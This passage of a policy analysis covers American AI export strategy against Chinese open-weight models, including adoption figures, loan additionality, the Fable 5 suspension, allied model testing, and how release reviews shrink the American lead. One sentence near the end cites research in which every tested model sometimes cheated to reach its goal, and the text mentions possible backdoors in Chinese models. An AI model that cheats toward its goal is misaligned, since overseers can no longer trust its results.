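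The download counts are Hugging Face figures reported in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. The notice also gives a total of 3 billion downloads for Qwen, but that includes other platforms, so it isn't comparable with the American figures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats downloads only as the closest available proxy for adoption.

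The measures of adoption diverge widely in South Korea. The country is the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and Microsoft found very little use of DeepSeek there. But of the 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models and 35.9 percent on American ones, according to a Korean think tank's study reported in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026). The study counts all published models equally, including abandoned experiments and successful products.

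CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the combined cloud share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the comparison with Alibaba comes from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. The chip projection comes from DIGITIMES (2026), which says low manufacturing yields, scarce memory and the popularity of Nvidia's software are holding Chinese vendors back. The gap in computing power is probably wider. The Council on Foreign Relations projected that, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production, Huawei's chips would supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026.

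Much of the market is still open because most working-age people do not yet use generative AI. In early 2026, 27.5 percent of them used it in richer countries, compared with 15.4 percent in poorer ones, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. iAfrica reports Microsoft's estimates as 10.1 percent for Nigeria and 8.7 percent for Kenya.

### What foreign buyers want

Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most people use free versions, so the difference doesn't affect them. Price matters more to companies that process a lot of text, but even they don't choose on price alone. The investor Tunguz (2025) noted from OpenRouter's data that drastic price differences did not fully shift demand, because customers kept paying for closed models for their most important work.

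A model also has to work in the buyer's language. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 to 30.7 percent in the second half of 2025, and Microsoft cites the models' improved Korean as one reason, alongside government policy and a craze for cartoon-style pictures. American developers once supported more languages than Chinese developers did, but that advantage has largely disappeared.

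Governments care more than individuals do about who controls the data and the computers. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS argue that many countries are more interested in defining AI sovereignty for themselves than in Washington's definition, according to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026). One technical answer is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so the cloud company can't read it, but it costs more than ordinary cloud service. CNAS (2026) suggests the export programme could pay part of the difference for health, finance and defence work.

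Confidential computing protects a ministry's data, but it doesn't stop a supplier from cutting the ministry off. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that a country's ability to build critical digital infrastructure may come to depend on White House approval. The university is not a neutral source, but the suspension of Fable 5 gave foreign customers a reason to take the warning seriously. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids much of this risk. It can also inspect and alter the model, two of the attractions listed in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

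Buyers also need financing, and Chinese companies can often bring loans from state banks. Chinese companies get more help from diplomats than American ones do, since China approaches more countries, earlier and more often. Wang and Siler-Evans think this help may matter for government contracts but doubt that embassies influence what ordinary people use. American officials can lose a contract by attacking the buyer's laws. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* advises Washington to accept that other countries may regulate and tax technology companies, provided they don't discriminate.

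### Three governments' choices

The United Arab Emirates chose an American offer and accepted its security conditions because it wanted computing power on a scale that only Nvidia could supply, and had the money to pay for it. Huawei was offering potential customers in the Gulf small volumes of an older chip, according to GuruFocus' *Huawei's AI Chip Play*. The Emirati company G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

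In November 2025 Singapore's state-funded AI programme, AI Singapore, released a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, built on the Chinese model Qwen. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google. Singapore still joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition a few weeks later. Its engineers could pick the base model that suited the region's languages without changing the country's chips, cloud providers or alliances.

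Malaysia has dealt with both American and Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, presented a national AI system that the local company Skyvast was running on Huawei chips. TrendForce (2025) reported a plan to install 3,000 high-performance chips by 2026. The US government had just warned companies about using Huawei's advanced chips, and Malaysia's government quickly distanced itself from the project, describing it as a private venture. Malaysia also became a major location for data centres full of Nvidia chips, which bring in far more investment. It had good reason to keep both suppliers interested, but doing so made American officials worry about where the Nvidia chips would end up.

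### Five ways to win customers

Supporters of complete packages argue that the largest ecosystem wins. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, by the America First Policy Institute (a think tank close to President Trump), cites CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. So many programmers have learned CUDA that a rival chip is less attractive even if it is just as fast. For packages, the government would mainly provide staff time and take on the risk of any loans. IFP objects that the government has neither the diplomatic and technical capacity to make deals in every market nor the money to support companies everywhere. Buyers also may not want to depend on one group of suppliers. CNAS (2025) recommends standards that let buyers replace individual vendors, which would make packages easier to sell but would also make it easier for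 buyers to switch away from them.

Selling chips widely needs less public money, because the buyers pay. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* argues for winning markets now, while China is still increasing production. The main objection is that chips sold to one country can serve customers from another. The America First Policy Institute reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used a Malaysian data centre with 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The November rule requires licences for much of this trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that deciding country by country would lead either to lopsided deals or to a licensing logjam. Selling chips also does not guarantee sales of American models, because the buyer can run Qwen on Nvidia's hardware.

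A third strategy is to subsidise use in poorer countries. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) argues that the United States should concentrate its export promotion there. Companies have less reason to enter these markets without help, and Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* points out that their Chinese competitors have state finance. Paying for a $5 monthly subscription for ten million people would cost $600 million a year. Some of those people would have used a free version anyway, and others might leave when the subsidy ended.

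The government could also encourage American companies to offer open-weight models, which would suit buyers who want control. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, see permissive licences as necessary to counter the influence China hopes to gain from its own models. But somebody still has to pay for training, and a developer that releases an open model gives up income and control. An Indonesian ministry, for example, could run an American open model on Huawei chips without paying any American company.

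Building joint capacity with allies takes longest. A new mine in the West, for example, takes 14 years on average to start operating, according to an estimate used by the America First Policy Institute. More than 20 countries have joined Pax Silica, and the State Department wants $250 million for a fund to attract private investment in minerals, chips and related infrastructure. Allies are more likely to stay with a system if their own companies have a share in it, though a successful partner may also become a competitor. CNAS has proposed letting some allied companies into the export programme on reciprocal terms.

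No single strategy suits every country. The UAE could pay for its own chips, so it didn't need a subsidy, while Kenya may need finance more than priority for a chip licence. An open-weight model might have kept Singapore's language project on an American base model, but an export package would not have helped, since nobody there was looking for a new data centre.

### Joining promotion to controls

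In early 2025, *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, made the case for combining these tools. It describes American policy as relying on a strong domestic industry and on keeping key technology from China. It argues that this may not be enough and that the government should also promote American AI in strategically important markets. The government would finance computing infrastructure, train people to use AI, and negotiate trade agreements that favour trusted American providers and enforce strong security standards.

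Loans and quick access to chips give countries a reason to accept inspections. They also offer something in return to countries that lose access to Chinese equipment under American pressure. But officials who want a deal may relax these conditions to get it.

The America First Policy Institute wants to do the same thing on a larger scale. It would reserve up to about $75 billion for AI exports, a quarter of the remaining lending and investment capacity of the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation. It fears that minerals and energy projects will otherwise use up the money. Five American companies have committed at least $660 billion to AI infrastructure in 2026, so even $75 billion would matter mostly where private investors won't put their money.

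In return, exporters would face stricter checks. Chips would report their location to BIS, and large data centres would have to identify their customers and refuse Chinese ones. In countries with a high risk of diversion, exporters would have to sell chips as part of a full American package. This last rule might be self-defeating in a country like Malaysia, where a buyer who wanted only chips would also have to take American models and infrastructure.

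### Would the sale have happened anyway?

A public loan is additional if it leads to something that would not have happened without it. Consider a hypothetical Kenyan company that plans a $100 million data centre, including $60 million of American equipment and services. The Export-Import Bank lends it $40 million. The effect depends on what the company would have done otherwise:

| Without the public loan | American exports without it | Exports added by the loan |
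|---|---|---|
| A commercial bank lends the money | $60 million | None |
| The company cancels the project | None | $60 million |
| A Chinese state bank lends, and the company buys from Huawei | None | $60 million, and Huawei loses the sale |

In the first case, a public loan at 6 percent instead of a commercial bank loan at 10 percent would save the company only $1.6 million in its first year. Officials could still hold a signing ceremony and count $60 million of exports.

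They can't observe what would have happened, so they have to estimate it:

additional exports = exports with the loan − expected exports without it

If there was a 70 percent chance that a commercial bank would have financed the deal instead, and there would otherwise have been no American sale, the loan adds an average of 60 − (0.7 × 60) = $18 million in American sales. If the chance was only 20 percent, it adds $48 million. The lender could therefore get more than twice the effect from the same $40 million by choosing deals that commercial banks are less likely to finance.

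This problem underlies the warning that Winter-Levy and Tawil gave in June. They want the administration to treat the export programme as economic statecraft. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate their need for help, so Commerce could ask for evidence of it, such as a rejected loan application or a competing Chinese bid, and be suspicious of any deal that a company had announced before applying. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, which supports the programme, concedes that well-connected companies have too often captured export promotion.

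The America First Policy Institute's best evidence for spending more is a study by Matray and colleagues, who found that each dollar of Export-Import Bank finance added $4.50 of American exports. That is a good reason not to assume that public loans merely replace private ones. But the figure is an average across many industries, and the Kenyan deal involves only $1.50 of exports in total for each dollar lent. AI chips are also scarce. If Nvidia would have sold the same chips to someone else, the loan does not increase total American exports, although it might still keep Huawei out of Kenya. Officials should decide whether they are lending to increase exports or to keep Huawei out.

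### Does early adoption lock customers in?

Most arguments for acting quickly assume that a country's first choice is hard to reverse. The America First Policy Institute compares AI to mobile networks, where the European GSM standard beat the American CDMA standard, though CDMA was arguably the better technology. GSM had more than 90 percent of the market by 2014. Phones had to work with the towers around them, so every new GSM network made GSM phones more useful and CDMA phones less so.

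Models don't depend on one another in this way. Many developers accept requests in the format OpenAI made popular, which makes switching easier. The institute also lists the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, among the standards that help American companies win. But that standard is open, so Chinese models can use it too, and customers who adopt it can change models more easily.

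The evidence so far suggests that developers switch models. In 2023, 79.5 percent of new models from South Korean accounts had an American base and 1.2 percent had a Chinese one. Most of these developers no longer build on Llama, as they would if early adoption had locked them in. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek had nearly 80 percent of open-model use in early 2025 and about half that by the end of the year. MiniMax and Kimi then took the lead before losing it to others, according to Tunguz. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more readily than a government ministry would.

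Cloud customers are more likely to stay because they have stored data, trained staff and written software around one company's services, and moving all of it can take years. Synergy put Amazon's share of the cloud market at a little over 32 percent in 2021 and just under 30 percent in a later comparison. But by the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had lost three percentage points in a year and Google had gained three, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Because the market is growing so fast, this shift may only reflect new customers choosing Google rather than existing customers leaving Amazon.

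A model can become harder to replace once a government has spent a year approving it for hospital use. Defaults also affect which models people use. Transsion, Africa's largest phone maker, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones in 2025. The America First Policy Institute calculates that more than 40 percent of African smartphone users now have a Chinese model as their default. They can still open ChatGPT, but many people never change a default. An agreement with one phone company could therefore win more African users than building a data centre would.

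The US would gain more lasting influence by spending public money on data centres and cloud services than on persuading people to try a particular model. A Kenyan company that starts with Qwen this year can switch to an American model next year if a better or cheaper one is available, but if it has just bought a data centre full of Huawei chips, it will probably keep them until they wear out.

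## How does each decision limit the other two?

Foreign customers can replace a model far more easily than a data centre, and the Commerce Department gave them a reason to do so in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to Fable 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching the model off for everyone, so nobody could use it for nineteen days. When the department issued the order, it was also accepting proposals for its programme to export American AI.

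### What foreign customers did when they lost Fable

The order made no exception for allies. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries affected. The European Commission objected within two days, according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Euronews, 2026). *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended that access within days.

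Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes other politicians. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own models, including open-weight ones, to avoid "digital colonization". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not blame anyone but said Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals could have depended on it.

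There is less evidence that contracts changed. France cited the suspension when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. A government needs more than a few days to plan such a change, so the suspension probably strengthened an existing plan. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, told Tom's Hardware that businesses were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models, but the article names none of these businesses. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others in Britain announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model at about the same time.

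None of these reports names a foreign customer that left Anthropic for good. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company warned that the government could impose similar restrictions again, which could damage its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning isn't evidence that customers left.

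In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026) compares the Fable order to the Snowden episode of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary, because both treated allies as adversaries. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to America.

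Foreign anger after Snowden's leaks changed laws more than it changed purchases. Three American companies still received about two-thirds of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in spring 2026. Foreign customers may be quicker to leave American models, because models are easier to switch than cloud providers.

Governments also found it hard to turn their anger into pressure on Washington. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, in late June, while they were still cut off from the models. On 1 July an EU spokesman said the bloc was using another American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it sought access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), thought neither foreign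 markets nor the risk of retaliation had influenced the decision.

Some customers want American hardware without depending on American models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would gain from this, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". A ministry could do this by running a Chinese or European open-weight model on Nvidia chips. American companies would still sell the chips but lose the sale of the model.

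The US government shares this worry. A national security memorandum from June says that no vendor should be able to disable an AI system that American personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington made Anthropic do this to allied governments a week later.

Exempting allies from future orders would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic could keep serving a known partner, such as a Japanese bank in its Glasswing programme, but it still couldn't tell a Canadian Fable user from a Chinese one. Running a model inside a foreign government's data centre would reassure that government more, but the weights would leave Anthropic's servers, which would make them easier to steal and harder for Washington to control.

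### Can foreign governments test American models?

Britain's AISI tests American models before release, but it can't legally require developers to provide them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement is. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. AISI regained access after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

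The text of the August framework is secret, so outsiders don't know whether it permits developers to share unreleased models with foreign governments. The White House made a separate request in September, which suggests that the framework didn't already forbid such sharing. The framework may leave the matter to officials. British testers can work with the models again, but another private request could stop them.

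The United States could also lose allied help with testing models. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and it tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. CEPA doubts that the US government has enough expertise to run these evaluations alone. Britain and Canada agreed on 13 October to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they need American developers' cooperation to test unreleased closed models.

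A foreign company, such as a bank, that wants early access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models may need Washington's approval as well as the developer's. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which cites CNBC's anonymous sources, the government must now approve additions to both developers' early-access lists. The White House calls participation voluntary.

### How much of the American lead does a delay use up?

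A delay also shortens the time an American model is on sale before a similar Chinese open-weight model appears. If *L* is the American lead in days and *d* is the delay, the time without an open rival is:

time without an open rival = L − d

This assumes that the Chinese model arrives on the same date whether or not the American one is late. Government testers put the general lead at about eight months, and Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview put the cyber lead at about five. With 30-day months, the results are:

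| Lead | No delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, 8 months | 240 days | 210 days (12.5% lost) | 150 days (37.5% lost) |
| Cyber ability, 5 months | 150 days | 120 days (20% lost) | 60 days (60% lost) |

The 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 used up about 5 percent of the general lead or 8 percent of the cyber lead. A 90-day review, which the White House considered in May, would use up much more. Any delay uses up a larger share of the cyber lead than of the general lead, and cybersecurity is the only field tested under the June order.

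The lead is uncertain and seems to be shrinking. The AI Security Institute's cyber estimate was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. A 90-day delay would have left 90 to 210 days of lead on the first estimate, and leaves 30 to 120 on the second. If the lead keeps shrinking, a review of fixed length will use up a larger share of it each year. The loss doesn't build up from one model to the next, though, so if every American release comes 30 days late, the lead stays 30 days shorter.

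RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release and export could let Chinese rivals win the competition for foreign sales. The calculation supports that warning more strongly for a 90-day delay than for a 30-day one, but the calculation omits three things.

First, it counts every day of delay as a loss, though defenders can use the time. Suppose trusted partners get a model 30 days before everyone else, and an open-weight rival with the same cyber skills appears on day 150. The partners have 30 days to fix flaws before ordinary customers can use the model, and the developer then has 120 days of general sales before the rival appears. With no delay, the developer gets all 150 days of general sales, but defenders get no head start on anyone who can bypass the model's safeguards.

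The sum also leaves out that a developer can use its new model for its own research while the public waits. A late release therefore need not delay the next model, though it does postpone the revenue that pays for that research. Because developers can use a model internally before release, a review just before release does little to slow dangerous development, as Chatham House points out.

Finally, a Chinese developer that needs the American model's answers for distillation can't start collecting them until it gets access. Let *s* be the number of days the Chinese model slips for each day of American delay. Then:

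time without an open rival = L − (1 − s) × d

If *s* is 0.5, a 90-day delay reduces the cyber lead by 45 days instead of 90, leaving 105 days. If *s* is 1, the delay doesn't reduce the lead, because both models are equally late. Nobody has measured *s*. GLM-5.3 is evidence that *s* is low for hacking, because Zhipu had little chance to collect Mythos Preview's answers. *s* could be higher for Kimi K3 if the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable, which Moonshot denies.

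The current review covers only closed models, so American developers wait to release theirs, while Moonshot can publish its weights immediately. An American developer could in principle avoid the review by publishing its weights too, but the government would then lose its best chance to deal with a dangerous model.

The administration is handling these decisions separately. A source told Axios in August that the framework was a way for companies to cooperate before release, and that limits on using Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately". So officials could lengthen the review without considering how many customers would switch to Kimi or Qwen.

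### Would allies follow an American ban?

Washington would find it easier to ask allies to avoid Chinese models if it restricted them at home. The export programme rejects any package that contains a Chinese model, but American companies may still build on these models. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer support, which makes it harder for American diplomats to warn other governments about it.

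Britain's decisions about Huawei suggest that America's example may not be enough to persuade its allies. Washington had restricted Huawei at home by 2019 and pressed Britain to follow, but in January 2020 Britain let the company supply part of its 5G networks. Britain reversed that decision in July, after new American export controls had cut Huawei off from chips it needed. The November rule on computing power could similarly make future Chinese models less attractive, but it can't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

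Allies may also see a ban as protection for American sellers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that British start-ups need cheap open-weight models to compete with established companies. It also cites AISI research in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach its goal, and says that a model's country of origin reveals little about this kind of cheating. After the Fable suspension, a foreign government could add that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a downloaded Chinese model.

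A US ban on Chinese open-weight models would affect American exports even if every other government ignored it. Suppose an American company and a Canadian one both offer a customer-service assistant to a Brazilian bank. The Canadian company could build its product on Alibaba's Qwen, while the American one would have to use another model, perhaps at a higher price. If the ban also covered American cloud companies' foreign data centres, Amazon would have to stop hosting Qwen for customers in Brazil, and Alibaba could offer to host it for them instead. This would weaken American cloud companies, which are among the country's most successful AI exporters.

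A narrow restriction would avoid most of this damage. Keeping Chinese models out of American power stations would give diplomats a security argument to use abroad, and it wouldn't stop Amazon from serving Brazilian customers. But it would give allies less reason to restrict the models in ordinary business.

### Three coherent combinations

CEPA argues that denying capabilities to China and building a competitive AI industry are becoming hard to do at once. The government can still choose policies on the three questions that support each other:

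| Combination | American frontier models | Chinese open-weight models at home | Sales abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight control | Approval required for dangerous capabilities | Restricted | Trusted buyers, under security conditions |
| Open competition | Short, voluntary review | Allowed | Most buyers, with assured access |
| Rules by tested capability | Limits above a published threshold | Limits at the same threshold | Limits at the same threshold, with testing shared among allies |

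Tight control works better if Americans who can't get a dangerous model from Anthropic also can't rent a Chinese equivalent from an American host. But that restriction would deprive start-ups of cheap Chinese models, and tight control would lose the US some foreign sales because buyers would know the government might refuse them the best products. Tight control also has a political drawback, since many people, Leicht writes in *Locked Down*, find the likely government interventions almost as appalling as security hawks find the technology.

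This combination depends on keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers, and the evidence on hacking already counts against it. Moonshot published a model comparable to Mythos 5 within five months, and attackers abroad can download it regardless of American law. The case for the combination would weaken further if allies refused to impose similar restrictions, or if the cyber lead became shorter than the time a review takes. The case would be much stronger for a capability that Chinese developers were years from matching, which might be true in some areas of biology.

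Open competition gives customers the most choice and foreign buyers the most reliable access. Under this policy, the government would publish a short review process, promise not to cut off ordinary customers, and help American open-weight developers compete with Chinese ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering ways to encourage more American open models, according to CEPA. But the government would give up most of its power to stop a dangerous release and accept that many American companies would depend on Chinese developers for new versions.

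A major attack that a longer review would probably have prevented, or a confirmed backdoor in a widely used Chinese model, would be strong evidence against this approach. Its case for exports would also fail if foreign customers kept moving to Chinese models after several years of dependable access to American models, because that would suggest price or control mattered more to them than the risk of losing service.

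If rules were based on tested capability, officials would consider what a model can do before considering who made it. Europe already has part of such a system. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office published legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, whereas the American threshold is classified, according to RUSI. The Center for American Progress proposes safeguards that would apply to restrictions on both open-weight and closed models.

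The threshold for restricting models could be fixed, or it could rise with the best model that anyone can download. A fixed threshold at the level of Mythos 5 would still apply to American models after Moonshot had published a comparable one. A rising threshold would have lifted restrictions on models at that level in November 2026, because restricting them would no longer keep their capabilities from attackers. But it would also let the least cautious open-weight developer set the threshold for everyone else.

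If the government regulates models by capability, it can't favour American products, and its rules would stop some American open-weight releases. The rules also wouldn't cover risks unrelated to capability, such as backdoors and dependence on a supplier, so the government would still need separate limits on Chinese models in power stations.

This approach needs tests that predict harm. RUSI notes that developers describe many of their evaluations as harmless stand-ins for real tasks, with results that depend on the tools a model gets. The threshold would offer little protection if models that passed were regularly used in serious attacks, or if users could cheaply train a dangerous skill into an open-weight model after it passed. Allies would also have to accept one another's results, which they can't do if Washington keeps its tests secret and decides month by month whether Britain may run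 its own.
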